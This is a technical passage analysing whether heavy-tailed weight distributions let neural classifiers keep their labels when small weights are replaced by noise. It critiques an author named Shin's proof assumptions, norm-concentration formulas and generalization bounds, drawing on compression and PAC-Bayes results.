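### What the proof assumes about the weights

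The repaired bound requires the small entries to be independent of one another, as well as to have a mean of zero. Symmetry alone is not enough. Suppose we toss a single coin to choose one sign for all the small entries. Each entry is then symmetric about zero, but they all have the same sign, so the error for flat vectors again grows in proportion to N.

The vectors u and v must also be independent of A, because the proof treats the products a_ij as fixed numbers. Consider a row of 10,000 small entries, each +0.1 or −0.1 at random. If we fix an input of length one beforehand, its product with the row is typically about 0.1 in size. If we instead choose the input after seeing the row, giving each component size 0.01 and the sign of the matching entry, the product is 10.

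Training creates the same kind of match by adjusting the weights to the inputs. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) write out the first update of the last layer under stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm. The weight matrix changes by minus the step size times an error signal for each class times the list of features. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the row of the correct class moves in the direction of the features. When the network processes the same example again, the changes in that row add a sum of squared features, none of them negative, to the logit.

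Changes too small to notice in individual weights can therefore have a large total effect. Suppose 10,000 features all equal 1 and the weights in a row start as random numbers with standard deviation 0.01. Their contribution to the logit has a standard deviation of 1. If training raises every weight by 0.001, the logit rises by 10. Each weight has moved by only a tenth of its typical size, so a histogram of the weights would look almost the same. At a threshold of 0.05, practically all the weights would count as small, and replacing them would remove the whole increase.

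Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly weights and inputs line up during training in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*. They divided the typical size of a layer's output by the typical sizes of its weights and inputs, and expressed the result as a power of n, the number of inputs. Independent weights and inputs give an exponent of 0.5, and perfect alignment gives 1.

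In language models with 1.9 billion parameters and n = 4,096, the exponent started at 0.5, as expected for random weights. In the last layer, it peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 under two of the four schemes tested for scaling a network with its width, including the standard one, and above 0.9 under the other two. An exponent of 0.7 to 0.8 means the outputs were about 5 to 12 times as large as independence would predict, and 0.9 means about 28 times. These figures are for whole weight matrices trained with the Adam algorithm, so they do not show how much of the alignment comes from the small entries.

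Haas and colleagues separated the changes made by training from the random starting weights. In a transformer, the alignment between those changes and the layer's inputs could weaken during training, but it depended very little on the network's width, even after about 2,000 batches of training data. If the changes had become effectively independent of the inputs, their alignment would have fallen with width, in proportion to 1/√n. *How to Train Your Wide Neural Network Without Backprop* (2021) reports a related result for infinitely wide networks, in which the trained weights capture the statistics of their layer's inputs.

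The problem remains when the network is tested on new photographs. A new photograph is independent of the trained weights because it wasn't used in training. But if cat photographs share certain features, training has pushed the cat weights for those features in a consistent direction. The weights then no longer have independent random signs, and the bound fails for that reason instead.

Part of the independence assumption can be justified in some settings. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) shows that in a certain limit of very wide networks, the weights of different hidden units evolve without correlation. This result does not cover independence among the weights of a single unit, or between the weights and the data.

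Shin acknowledges that independent, identically distributed entries are probably unrealistic for a trained network, but suggests that the large entries, which the method keeps, may be the correlated ones, while the small ones are approximately independent. That could be true of some networks, but it assumes much of what resilient classification is supposed to explain, because small entries that are independent noise carry no organised signal to lose. Approximate independence is also not enough, since a very weak pattern spread over many weights can outweigh their random part, as the example with 10,000 features shows.

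The theory Shin builds on avoids assumptions of this kind. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) treat the trained network as fixed and randomize the compression. Their simplest example is a two-class classifier with a single weight vector c of length one. On every training input of length one, its output is on the correct side of zero by at least γ. The method changes each weight c_i to γ²/(8c_i) with probability 8c_i²/γ² and sets it to zero otherwise.

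A small weight therefore usually disappears, but when it survives, it becomes much larger. Multiplying the probability by the new value gives exactly c_i, so the average contribution of every weight stays the same. If thousands of small weights all favour one class, the larger values of the few that survive make up, on average, for the weights that were removed. On average only about 8/γ² weights remain, and for any fixed input of length one, the output changes by more than γ with probability at most 1/8. This bound holds however the trained weights are arranged, whereas Shin's method always discards the small entries and so requires the assumption that their contributions cancel.

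## How heavy tails concentrate a matrix in few entries

If heavy tails help preserve labels, they must do so through the large entries. For the Pareto distribution, simple formulas give the number of large entries and their share of the matrix's total size.

Under the Pareto law that Shin assumes, with minimum w_m, the probability that an entry is large is

p = (w_m/τ)^α

A matrix with n entries therefore has np large entries on average. If the entries are independent, the number X of large entries follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. For any k between np and n, Shin bounds the chance of finding at least k:

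P(X ≥ k) ≤ (np/k)^k × ((1 − p)/(1 − k/n))^(n−k)

This is the standard Chernoff bound for a binomial count, and it is correct. With 10,000 entries and p = 0.1, the expected number of large entries is 1,000, and the probability of 1,200 or more is below one in a billion. In a big matrix of independent entries, α and τ therefore almost determine the number of large entries.

### Do heavier tails leave more or fewer weights to replace?

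At τ = 10 w_m, a matrix keeps 10 percent of its entries if α = 1 and 0.1 percent if α = 3, so heavier tails (smaller α) leave fewer entries to replace. Shin accepts this in a remark on the generalization bound, which grows with the number of retained entries and is therefore better for a larger α. But this contradicts the definition of resilient classification, under which a smaller α lets us replace more of the matrix.

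The two statements are compatible if they hold different quantities fixed, although Shin does not say which. The remark holds the threshold fixed. If we instead fix the fraction q of entries to keep, the threshold is w_m q^(−1/α), which for q = 1 percent is 100 w_m when α = 1 and 4.6 w_m when α = 3. Both matrices keep the same number of entries, but those in the heavier-tailed matrix are much larger. Its largest replaced entries are also more than 20 times as large, which loosens the error bound accordingly. Heavier tails then help only if the margin grows by more than the error does.

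Shin's experiments use a threshold of one standard deviation of the weights, which depends on α. For Pareto entries with random signs and α above 2, the standard deviation is w_m √(α/(α−2)), and the fraction of entries beyond it is ((α−2)/α)^(α/2), or 25 percent for α = 4, 19 percent for α = 3 and 7 percent for α = 2.2. With this threshold, a larger fraction of entries is replaced when the tails are heavier, as the definition states. But the replacement noise has the same standard deviation as the weights, so it also grows. At α = 2.2 the noise has a standard deviation of 3.3 w_m, while half of the entries are below 1.4 w_m in magnitude.

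Counting replaced entries can also mislead, because the count doesn't measure how much of the matrix's effect the retained entries carry. A last layer with 10 classes and 64 features has 640 weights. If τ = 10 w_m and α = 3, the layer has 0.64 large entries on average, and with probability 53 percent it has none. If it has none, we could replace every entry, but the logits would then be pure noise. If α = 1, about 64 large entries remain, or about six per class.

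### The share of the norm in the largest entries

The squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries, is a natural measure of that effect. If the entries are independent with mean zero and the features have similar sizes, the large entries contribute the same share of the mean squared logit as they do of the squared norm.

The density of a Pareto entry is α w_m^α w^(−α−1). For α above 2, the average of w² is finite, and the part of it that comes from entries above τ is

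∫ w² · α w_m^α w^(−α−1) dw, from τ to infinity, = α w_m^α τ^(2−α) / (α − 2)

Setting τ = w_m gives the whole average, α w_m² / (α − 2). The ratio of the two is (w_m/τ)^(α−2). Since the fraction of entries above τ is q = (w_m/τ)^α, the top fraction q holds this share of the squared norm:

q^(1 − 2/α)

Shin uses the same integral to estimate the squared output of the large entries alone. The calculation leaves out the products of different entries. These products average to zero only if the entries have mean zero, but Shin's entries are positive, so the products do not average to zero.

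Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011) derived a formula in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* that gives the share for the Laplace distribution as q(1 + ln(1/q) + ½ ln²(1/q)). The table compares several distributions.

| Distribution | Share in top 0.1% | Share in top 1% | Share in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 2.2 | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 10% | 22% | 46% |
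| Pareto, α = 4 | 3% | 10% | 32% |
| Laplace | 3% | 16% | 60% |
| Gaussian | 1% | 8% | 44% |

Only the Pareto law with α = 2.2 comes close to the concentration that resilient classification requires. At α = 3, keeping only the largest 1 percent of entries would discard 78 percent of the squared norm.

The table also shows that a distribution with a lighter tail can be more concentrated. The Laplace distribution has a lighter tail than any Pareto law, yet its top 1 percent of entries holds more of the norm than that of the Pareto law with α = 4, and its top 10 percent holds more than that of the law with α = 3. This is because many Laplace entries are close to zero and contribute almost nothing, whereas no Pareto entry is smaller than w_m. For a trained layer, computing the share directly is therefore safer than inferring it from a fitted α.

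These are averages for very large matrices. When α is 4 or less, the squared entries have infinite variance, and the share in a matrix of moderate size can differ considerably from the formula's value.

### One big jump

When α is below 2, the average of w² is infinite and the formula no longer applies. A few entries then dominate because of what probabilists call the principle of one big jump. If a sum of independent heavy-tailed numbers is unusually large, the most likely cause is one very large term, whereas with light tails the cause is usually many terms that are each somewhat larger than normal. For n independent positive terms with a power-law tail, the probability that the sum exceeds a very large x is about n times the probability that a given term does.

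The squares of the entries have tail index α/2, which is below 1. The largest of n squares is typically about w_m² n^(2/α), and the sum of all of them grows at the same rate. To compare the two, fix the largest square M. The others are independent draws below M, and their total averages

(α/2)/(1 − α/2) × n P(w² > M) × M

The factor n P(w² > M) averages 1 over many matrices, so the sum of all the squares is on average 1/(1 − α/2) times the largest square. This average ratio is 2 for α = 1, 4 for α = 1.5 and 20 for α = 1.9. At α = 1, the largest square is typically comparable to the sum of all the others, however large the matrix is.

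Gribonval and colleagues proved a theorem describing this behaviour. They draw N independent numbers from one continuous distribution, keep the largest fraction q and set the rest to zero. The relative error is the norm of the removed numbers divided by the norm of the whole list. If the variance is infinite, this error tends to zero as N grows, for every fixed q above zero. If the variance is finite, it tends to a positive number, the square root of 1 − s, where s is the share in the table.

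Gribonval and colleagues also give a rule for distributions with finite variance. It comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs a long list of numbers from a smaller set of random measurements. If the fourth moment is finite, which for a power law means α above 4, and there are few enough measurements, ordinary least squares is more accurate than a method that is given the positions of the largest numbers. They call such distributions incompressible. For numbers drawn from a Laplace distribution, least squares is more accurate when the number of measurements is less than about 15 percent of the number of unknowns. For a power law with α between 2 and 4, knowing which moments are finite is not enough to tell whether the distribution is incompressible.

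The theorem for infinite variance gives no rate, and convergence is very slow near α = 2. For Pareto entries and a fixed q, the share of the squared norm outside the top fraction eventually falls in proportion to N^(−(2/α − 1)). Reducing that share tenfold takes ten times as many entries when α = 1 and a thousand times as many when α = 1.5. When α = 1.9, it takes 10^19 times as many, so the limit is of little relevance to a network of any realistic size.

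### From random numbers to trained networks

Applying this theorem to a trained network requires weights that are close to independent and have infinite variance. In *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021) assume that as the layers become infinitely wide and training infinitely long, the weights become independent, and those within a layer share a power-law distribution with α below 2 and therefore infinite variance. They prove that one can keep any fixed fraction of the weights, however small, and remove the rest with an arbitrarily small relative error, provided the network is wide enough. Similar results hold for removing whole columns and, if the limiting distributions are symmetric stable laws, for removing the smaller singular values of the hidden layers.

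Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may not always hold. Earlier work had proved heavy tails for linear regression, and independence for networks with one hidden layer whose weights had finite variance, but no proof had established both properties together. The theorems would still hold without full independence if the dependence among the weights were weak enough.

In their experiments on image classifiers, heavier-tailed layers tolerated more pruning, but the amounts were modest. Allowing a relative error of 10 percent, which is 1 percent of the squared norm, they could remove roughly 24 to 37 percent of a layer's weights. Independent Gaussian weights would allow 27 percent and Laplace weights 35 percent, so most of this range can be explained without a power law. The average tail indices they estimated were mostly between 1.87 and 2, where the limit theorem has almost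 no practical effect. A later section examines such estimates.

Wan, Barsbey and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD*, replaced the assumption with a change to the training algorithm. At every step they add random noise from a stable law with α between 1 and 2 to the weights. Their network has one hidden layer of n units, each with its own column of incoming weights, and the output weights stay fixed at 1/n. The proof has three parts:

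1. With small enough steps, training stays close to a continuous random process driven by the same noise.
2. As n grows, the columns behave more and more like independent copies of one random process, with an error of at most a constant times 1/√n.
3. The distribution of each column has an infinite second moment, so the theorem of Gribonval and colleagues applies to the columns' norms.

For any fraction of columns kept and any target error, a wide enough network meets the target with high probability. The step size must be at most n^(−α/2−1), which is about 3 × 10^(−8) for 10,000 units and α = 1.75. With Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues prove that the weights are not compressible in this sense.

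They also measured what share of the columns they could remove while keeping 90 percent of the squared norm. For a network with 10,000 hidden units that classifies heartbeat recordings, the share was 11 percent without added noise, 30 percent with α = 1.9 and 60 percent with α = 1.75. The share would be 10 percent if all columns had the same norm, so training without added noise had left the norms almost equal. After pruning, test accuracy was 93.5 percent without added noise and 90.8 percent with α = 1.75, though the second figure varied widely between runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, noise with α = 1.75 lowered accuracy from 56.7 to 51.6 percent before any pruning. Removing half of the columns then lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 points.

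In this method, the heavy tail comes from the injected noise, not the data. A column can dominate the norm because it received large noise, so a concentrated norm does not show that the largest weights hold what the network has learned.

A network can be compressible even if its weights are not independent and do not follow a power law. In *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022) study random networks in which each hidden node has its own random variance, shared by all its outgoing weights. The total of these variances stays finite as the width grows. If a few nodes keep a substantial part of the total, removing any fixed fraction of the nodes, starting with those of lowest variance, changes the network's output by an amount that tends to zero. If the variances even out, the change does not tend to zero. In one of their examples, each variance is 1 with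 probability 2 divided by the width and otherwise 0. Only about two nodes are active, so the network is compressible although its weights have no power-law tail.

This result is about outputs, so it is more relevant to labels than a statement about norms. But it describes weights drawn from a chosen distribution, and Wan and colleagues point out that it covers the network only before training.

### Counting paths to a large logit

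Shin gives a more direct argument that heavy tails should protect labels. Suppose the features are all about 1 and the correct class needs a logit of c^M, where c is the scale of the weights. A row can reach that logit with c^(M−i) entries of size about c^i, for any i from 0 to M. Shin calls these alternatives paths and argues that, if the tail is heavy, we can replace all the entries below some size and still have many paths made of larger entries.

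The example uses values from a trained image classifier: c = 1.3, M = 5 and N = 64 entries per row. The target logit is 1.3^5, or about 3.7. One entry of size 3.7 would reach it, as would about two of size 2.2 or four of size 1. Shin plots the binomial bound on the probability of having enough entries of each size, for different values of α, and finds large regions where the bound is high.

However, a high upper bound on an event's probability does not make the event probable. For α = 1.5, an entry falls between c^5 and c^6 with probability 0.013 by Shin's formula. A row of 64 entries then has at least one in that range with probability 0.58, whereas the bound is 0.99. The bound also applies only when the required number of entries exceeds the expected number, so for α = 1.5 it does not apply to any path with i from 0 to 3.

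A further problem is that the formula is an approximation for the far tail, and the sizes in the example are only about one to four times the scale. Its constant, sin(πα/2)Γ(α)/π, shrinks to zero as α approaches 2. Taken literally, the formula predicts that a Gaussian row has no entries of any of these sizes. The exact distributions give a different picture:

| Size of entries | Number needed | Expected, Gaussian (α = 2) | Expected, Cauchy (α = 1) |
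|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 1.3 to 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 to 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.2 to 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 2.9 to 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 3.7 to 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The Cauchy row has more entries than the Gaussian row only in the highest range, so the heavy tail offers little advantage for a logit of 3.7. The argument is stronger for a logit far above the scale of the weights, because a Cauchy row of 64 entries has on average 1.3 entries above 20, while a Gaussian row of the same scale has practically none.

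Even then, the count leaves out the competing classes. If all rows follow the same distribution, every wrong class has about as many large positive and negative entries as the correct class, so its logit can be just as large. The predicted label depends on whether the correct class's large entries fall on features that are active for the input. Training may arrange this, but we cannot tell from the distribution of entry sizes whether it has.

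### When the largest entries set the top singular values

Heavy tails also affect the directions in which a matrix stretches its inputs most. Soshnikov (2004), in *Poisson Statistics for the Largest Eigenvalues of Wigner Random Matrices*, studied symmetric matrices with independent entries and α below 2. As the matrix grows, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its largest entry in absolute value tends to 1. The next few eigenvalues match the next few entries in the same way.

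The proof applies the one-big-jump idea to each row. The top eigenvalue is at least about as large as the largest entry, which follows from using a test vector whose only two nonzero components are at that entry's row and column indices. No eigenvalue can exceed the largest row sum of absolute values. Soshnikov proves that, with probability tending to 1, no row contains both a very large entry and other entries whose absolute values have a large sum. The largest row sum is therefore close to the largest entry, and so is the top eigenvalue.

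Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007), in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, extended the result to α below 4 and to rectangular matrices, where it describes the top singular values. When α is 2 or more, the entries must have mean zero. The largest entry of an N × N matrix grows like N^(2/α), while the many moderate entries together produce singular values up to about 2σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the entries. The largest entry outgrows these singular values only if 2/α exceeds 1/2, which means α must be below 4. Above α = 4, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the others.

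When α is between 2 and 4, the matrix may have to be very large before this happens. For α = 3 and random signs, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a largest entry of about 100 w_m, while the moderate entries produce singular values up to about 110 w_m. The condition on the mean also matters, because if the same entries were all positive, as in Shin's model, their average of 1.5 w_m would alone produce a singular value of about 1,500 w_m, and the top direction would reflect this average.

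When a single entry sets the top singular value, the corresponding singular direction links one feature to one class. This dependence can also be a weakness, as explained in a later section on attacks.

### Stable rank

The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared largest singular value. It is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and it rises as the others get closer to the largest. Shin argues informally that the stable rank should fall as α falls, and leaves a rigorous treatment open. For independent mean-zero entries, the results above give most of the answer. When α is below 2, the stable rank of a large matrix is close to the sum of the squared entries divided by the largest squared entry, so it averages about 1/(1 − α/2) regardless of the matrix's size. For α between 2 and 4, it grows like N^(2−4/α), and for α above 4, it is about N/4 in a square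 matrix.

Shin also plotted stable rank against a fitted power-law exponent for the last layers of 43 trained image classifiers. Smaller exponents tended to go with smaller stable ranks. Shin fitted a mixture of straight lines to the points but reported no measure of the relation's strength. The classifiers were trained on datasets with 10 or 100 classes. A last layer has one row per class, so its stable rank cannot exceed the number of classes, and the difference in class count alone could separate the points into groups.

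Stable rank also depends only on the singular values, which do not determine whether a few entries dominate. The plot is therefore consistent with heavy-tailed entries but is weak evidence for them.

Shin is interested in stable rank because it limits the layer cushion, which Arora and colleagues use to bound how errors grow from layer to layer. The cushion is the size of a layer's output on real data divided by the product of the layer's Frobenius norm and the input's norm. No output can be longer than the largest singular value times the length of the input, so the cushion is at most 1 divided by the square root of the stable rank. A stable rank of 4, for example, limits it to 0.5. A low stable rank allows a large cushion but does not guarantee one, since the real inputs may have only a small component along the dominant direction.

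## Carrying the error through many layers

The repaired bound covers the output of a single matrix. In a deep network, that output becomes the next layer's input, so an early error passes through every later layer before it reaches the logits. Whether the predicted label stays the same depends on the error's initial size and on how the later layers change the error.

### Why an error grows or shrinks

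An error shrinks relative to the signal when a layer stretches the signal more than it stretches the error. Suppose a layer doubles the first component of its input and halves the second, and an earlier replacement has added an error of length 1, split evenly between the two components. The error leaves the layer with length 1.46. If the input is (10, 0), the output is (20, 0), and the error falls from 10 percent of the signal's length to 7 percent. If the input is (0, 10), the output is (0, 5), and the error rises from 10 percent to 29 percent.

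Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, which gives a simple rule. If a layer has N inputs and the noise is a fraction r of the length of x, the noise in the output typically has length r‖W‖_F‖x‖/√N. The signal leaves with length μ‖W‖_F‖x‖, where μ is the layer cushion for that input. The relative error after the layer is therefore about

r / (μ√N)

With 1,000 inputs, the relative error shrinks if the cushion is above 0.032 and grows if the cushion is below that. A cushion of 0.1 cuts the relative error to about a third of its previous size.

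Arora and colleagues tested this on VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to one layer's input, scaled to 10 percent of that input's length, and measured the relative error at each later layer. They repeated this for different starting layers, and the error fell rapidly as it passed through later layers.

For a fixed input, replacement noise has the same form as the noise in this experiment, because it adds an independent Gaussian number to each output of the layer. The lost signal has a different form, because it depends on the trained weights and the input, and it may lie in the directions that later layers stretch most.

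Not all networks shrink errors. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked rounding errors through language models of the Qwen3 family. The errors kept growing in the middle layers of the smaller models, while the larger models mostly preserved them or reduced them slightly.

### From a short description to a guarantee

Arora and colleagues wanted to explain why networks with millions of weights do well on new examples. Earlier bounds multiplied together the largest singular value of each layer, as if every layer stretched an error by that factor. For VGG-19, the best of those bounds put the effective number of parameters at about 10^15, far more than the network's actual number of weights.

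Their alternative starts from a counting argument. If we fix a classifier before seeing the data, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on m training examples by more than s is at most e^(−2ms²). A classifier chosen after seeing the data may simply have been lucky on those examples, so we must allow for every classifier that could have been chosen. If b bits are enough to describe the chosen one, there are at most 2^b candidates. A union bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

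√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples. The gap is below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. That is enough for about 4,500 weights at 32 bits each, while a single layer of VGG-19 can have 2.4 million.

The compression framework therefore replaces the trained network f with a network g that has a shorter description. If g's logits stay close enough to f's on the training examples, g correctly classifies every example on which f gave the correct class a lead of more than γ. The training error of g is then at most f's margin loss, the share of training examples without such a lead. Adding the generalization gap to this margin loss bounds g's error on new examples. The bound extends to f only if f and g also agree on new inputs.

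The description need not include anything fixed before the training data are seen, which Arora and colleagues call a helper string. Their method draws k random matrices of +1s and −1s in advance, multiplies each one entry by entry with the weight matrix, adds up the products for each, and stores only the k sums. The sums and the random matrices are enough to rebuild an approximate weight matrix. Because the random matrices are a helper string, only the k sums count toward the length of the description, even though the matrices may contain millions of numbers.

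### Four quantities measured on the trained network

Arora and colleagues defined four quantities to control the error over many layers. In the definitions below, xⁱ is the output of layer i before the nonlinear function φ. J is the Jacobian from layer i to a later layer j, the matrix that describes how layer j responds to tiny changes in xⁱ.

| Quantity | Definition, over all training inputs | Helpful value |
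|---|---|---|
| Layer cushion μ_i | largest μ with μ‖Wⁱ‖_F‖φ(xⁱ⁻¹)‖ ≤ ‖xⁱ‖ | large |
| Interlayer cushion μ_ij | largest μ with μ‖J‖_F‖xⁱ‖ ≤ ‖Jxⁱ‖ | large |
| Activation contraction c | smallest c with ‖xⁱ‖ ≤ c‖φ(xⁱ)‖ | near 1 |
| Interlayer smoothness ρ | largest ρ for which the later layers' departure from linear behaviour is at most ‖noise‖‖xʲ‖/(ρ‖xⁱ‖) | large |

The proof uses the smallest interlayer cushion from layer i to any later layer, written μ_i→, and caps it at 1 divided by the square root of the layer's width. For a width of 1,000, it can't exceed about 0.032. The contraction c accounts for signal that the nonlinear function φ removes. If φ sets negative numbers to zero and those numbers make up half of the squared length, c is √2, or about 1.4. The proof also needs smoothness because noise can switch units on or off, after which the Jacobian no longer describes the network exactly.

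In VGG-19, training greatly increased the layer cushion, especially from layer 8 upward, where most of the weights are. The other three quantities stayed favourable. Arora and colleagues also trained two copies of a smaller classifier, AlexNet, one on randomly shuffled labels. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but the copy with shuffled labels had a smaller layer cushion and a larger contraction, and did no better than chance on new photographs.

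Even so, the framework did not produce a useful bound for VGG-19. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth, the effective number of parameters was about 5,000 in layer 18 but 3.5 million in layer 6, more than that layer's actual 590,000. Arora and colleagues list values for seven layers, which add up to 4.2 million. Dividing this total by 50,000 examples and taking the square root gives about 9, but a useful bound must be below 1.

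### Shin's induction

Shin keeps this proof but replaces small entries with Gaussian noise instead of using random sums. The induction replaces the layers one at a time, from first to last. The inductive claim is that after the first i of d layers have new weights, the relative error at every later layer is at most iε/d. Replacing the next layer may then add at most ε/d.

A third of that allowance goes to the error that the later layers would pass on if they behaved linearly. Suppose the one-layer bound holds with error ε_i‖W‖_F‖u‖‖v‖. The new error at layer j is then limited in four steps:

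1. Applying the one-layer bound to every row of the Jacobian gives at most ε_i‖W‖_F‖J‖_F times the length of the layer's current input.
2. Earlier replacements have at most doubled that input, and the contraction costs a factor of c, so the current input is at most 2c times as long as the original one.
3. By the definition of the layer cushion, ‖W‖_F times the length of the original input is at most ‖xⁱ‖/μ_i.
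4. By the definition of the interlayer cushion, ‖J‖_F‖xⁱ‖ is at most ‖xʲ‖/μ_i→.

Together these give 2cε_i‖xʲ‖/(μ_i μ_i→), which equals a third of the allowance if

ε_i = ε μ_i μ_i→ / (6cd)

The other two thirds cover departures from linear behaviour and require ρ to be at least 3d, which is 57 for VGG-19. Arora and colleagues report only that 1/ρ is a small constant. Shin suggests that networks with ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, do not need the smoothness condition because they equal their Jacobians. This is true at the original input but can fail as soon as the noise switches a unit on or off.

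The induction limits the relative error in the logits at the last layer to ε. The γ/√2 rule then guarantees that the label is unchanged if ε ≤ γ/(√2 L), where L is the length of the longest logit vector in the training set. For the first cat input, with logits 3.4, 1.4 and 0.7 and a margin γ of 2, this limit is 0.38.

Shin's version of the first step has no factor ‖W‖_F, and the proof instead assumes that every layer's Frobenius norm is at least 1. A more serious problem is that the one-layer bound requires the vectors u and v to be independent of the small entries, but the Jacobian depends on which units are active, and that depends partly on the layer's own weights. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by randomizing the compression rather than the weights.

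### How many entries the induction lets us replace

If we set this dependence aside and use the repaired one-layer bound with failure probability η, the threshold and the noise must satisfy

τ² + t ≤ ε_i² ‖W‖_F² / (2 ln(2/η))

In a network with three layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the illustrative (not measured) values c = 1.5, a layer cushion of 0.1, an interlayer cushion of 0.03, ε = 0.5 and η = 10⁻⁶ give ε_i = 0.000056. The Frobenius norm is 1,000 times the root-mean-square weight, so even with no noise (t = 0) the threshold can be only about 1 percent of the root-mean-square weight. If the entries are Gaussian, 0.8 percent of them lie below it in absolute value.

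The proof uses a smaller η because the bound must hold for every training example, layer and output at once. With 50,000 examples and an overall failure probability of 1 percent, η would be about 10⁻¹¹, which lowers the threshold by another quarter.

Arora and colleagues show their cushions only as plots, but we can infer from the effective number of parameters in VGG-19's layer 18, a layer with 512 × 512 weights, that μ_i μ_i→/c is about 0.014. This is seven times the value in the example, but the network is deeper and the layer narrower than in the example, which more than cancels the gain. With 19 layers and the same ε and η, the threshold is 0.6 percent of the root-mean-square weight, and about 0.5 percent of Gaussian entries lie below it.

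Heavy tails can help here, because a few huge entries raise the Frobenius norm and with it the permitted threshold. But the tails must be extremely heavy. For Pareto entries with random signs and α = 3 or 1.5, the threshold in the three-layer example is far below the smallest possible entry, so no entries can be replaced. At α = 1, the root-mean-square weight of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is typically about 1,900 times the minimum. The threshold is then about 19 times the minimum, and 95 percent of the entries lie below it. If the weights are also independent of the input, the cushion is closer to 0.03 than 0.1, and the share below the threshold drops to about 83 percent.

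That last correction points to a conflict between the induction and the one-layer bound. Independent mean-zero weights have a cushion of about 1/√N, at which noise neither grows nor shrinks. A larger cushion means that the weights line up with the inputs. In layer 18 of VGG-19 the cushion is at least 0.32, about seven times what independent weights would give. The induction needs this alignment, but the one-layer bound assumes that the small entries have none. Both can hold only if the alignment comes from the large entries, and neither Shin nor Arora and colleagues measured where it comes from.

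If it does come from the large entries, the proof is much too conservative. Suppose we replace the smaller half of the Gaussian entries in one layer of the example with noise of the same variance. With a cushion of 0.1, the typical error in that layer's output is 12 percent, and an unchanged next layer with the same cushion would reduce it to about 4 percent. The proof permits far less error because it covers the worst training input and adds the errors from different layers as if they all pointed the same way. Its tiny threshold therefore doesn't show that real networks are fragile, but it can't explain why a network would survive having most of its weights replaced.

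### Is the generalization bound below one?

Shin's final theorem states that, with high probability, the error rate of the compressed network on new examples is at most

margin loss of f on the training set + a term of order √(Σ k_i / m)

where k_i is the number of large entries kept in layer i. In the bound of Arora and colleagues, the cushions appear in the formula. Here they have disappeared from the main term, but they still limit how high each threshold τ_i can be, and so how small k_i can be.

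In the three-layer example, the induction keeps more than 99 percent of three million Gaussian entries, so with 50,000 training examples, √(Σ k_i/m) is about 7.7. To bring it below 1, we would have to keep fewer than 50,000 entries, or 1.7 percent, which would require a threshold more than 200 times as high as the induction allows. Pareto entries with α = 1 give a lower value, but it is still above 1, at 1.8, or 3.2 with the smaller cushion.

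The constants and logarithms that the theorem leaves out make the requirement stricter. A description of a sparse matrix must record both the positions and the values of the large entries. At 8 bits for each value and about 10 for its position, the limit of 144,000 bits allows roughly 8,000 entries in the whole network.

Shin calls the bound non-vacuous, meaning that it is below 1, but does not compute its value for any network. The value could not be computed from the experiments, because they replace entries only in the last layer and every weight in the other layers would still count toward the bound.

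The replacement noise G has as many entries as the weight matrix, so including it in the description would cancel the saving. If the noise were fixed before the training data are seen, it would be a helper string and would not count, but Shin never says that it is. This gap is easy to close by drawing a full matrix G in advance and using only the entries at positions where the weights turn out to be small. Alternatively, a standard random-number generator can produce the noise from a 32-bit seed, which adds only 32 bits to the description even if the seed is chosen after training.

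### Bounds with computed values

Other methods do give values below 1. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) lists results for CIFAR classifiers from work published in 2021. PAC-Bayes bounds typically apply to a network with random noise in its weights, and replace the count of candidates with a measure of how far training has moved the weights' distribution from a starting distribution chosen beforehand. For a 15-layer network, the bound on the error rate was 16.7 percent, and the measured test error was 14.9 percent. Much of the tightness came from training the starting distribution on 70 percent of the data. Testing the network at the centre of that distribution on the remaining data gave a better guarantee of 15.6 percent.

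A more recent result is closer to the compression framework. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed bounds for a four-billion-parameter language model that they trained further on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Only the change to the weights counts toward the bound, because the original model existed before this training and serves as a helper string. They restricted the change to a small set of adjustable numbers and rounded each number to one of five levels.

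With 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed accuracy on new tasks of the same kind was within 6 to 11 percent of the compressed model's measured accuracy, and above the original model's accuracy in all four subject areas. The training sets had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million examples. The size of the penalty implies that describing the change took no more than several thousand bits, far fewer than the 144,000 that the CIFAR-10 calculation allows. Zhu and colleagues kept the description short by training the model within a tiny set of possible changes. Shin's method instead tries to find a short description after the weights have been trained without that restriction.

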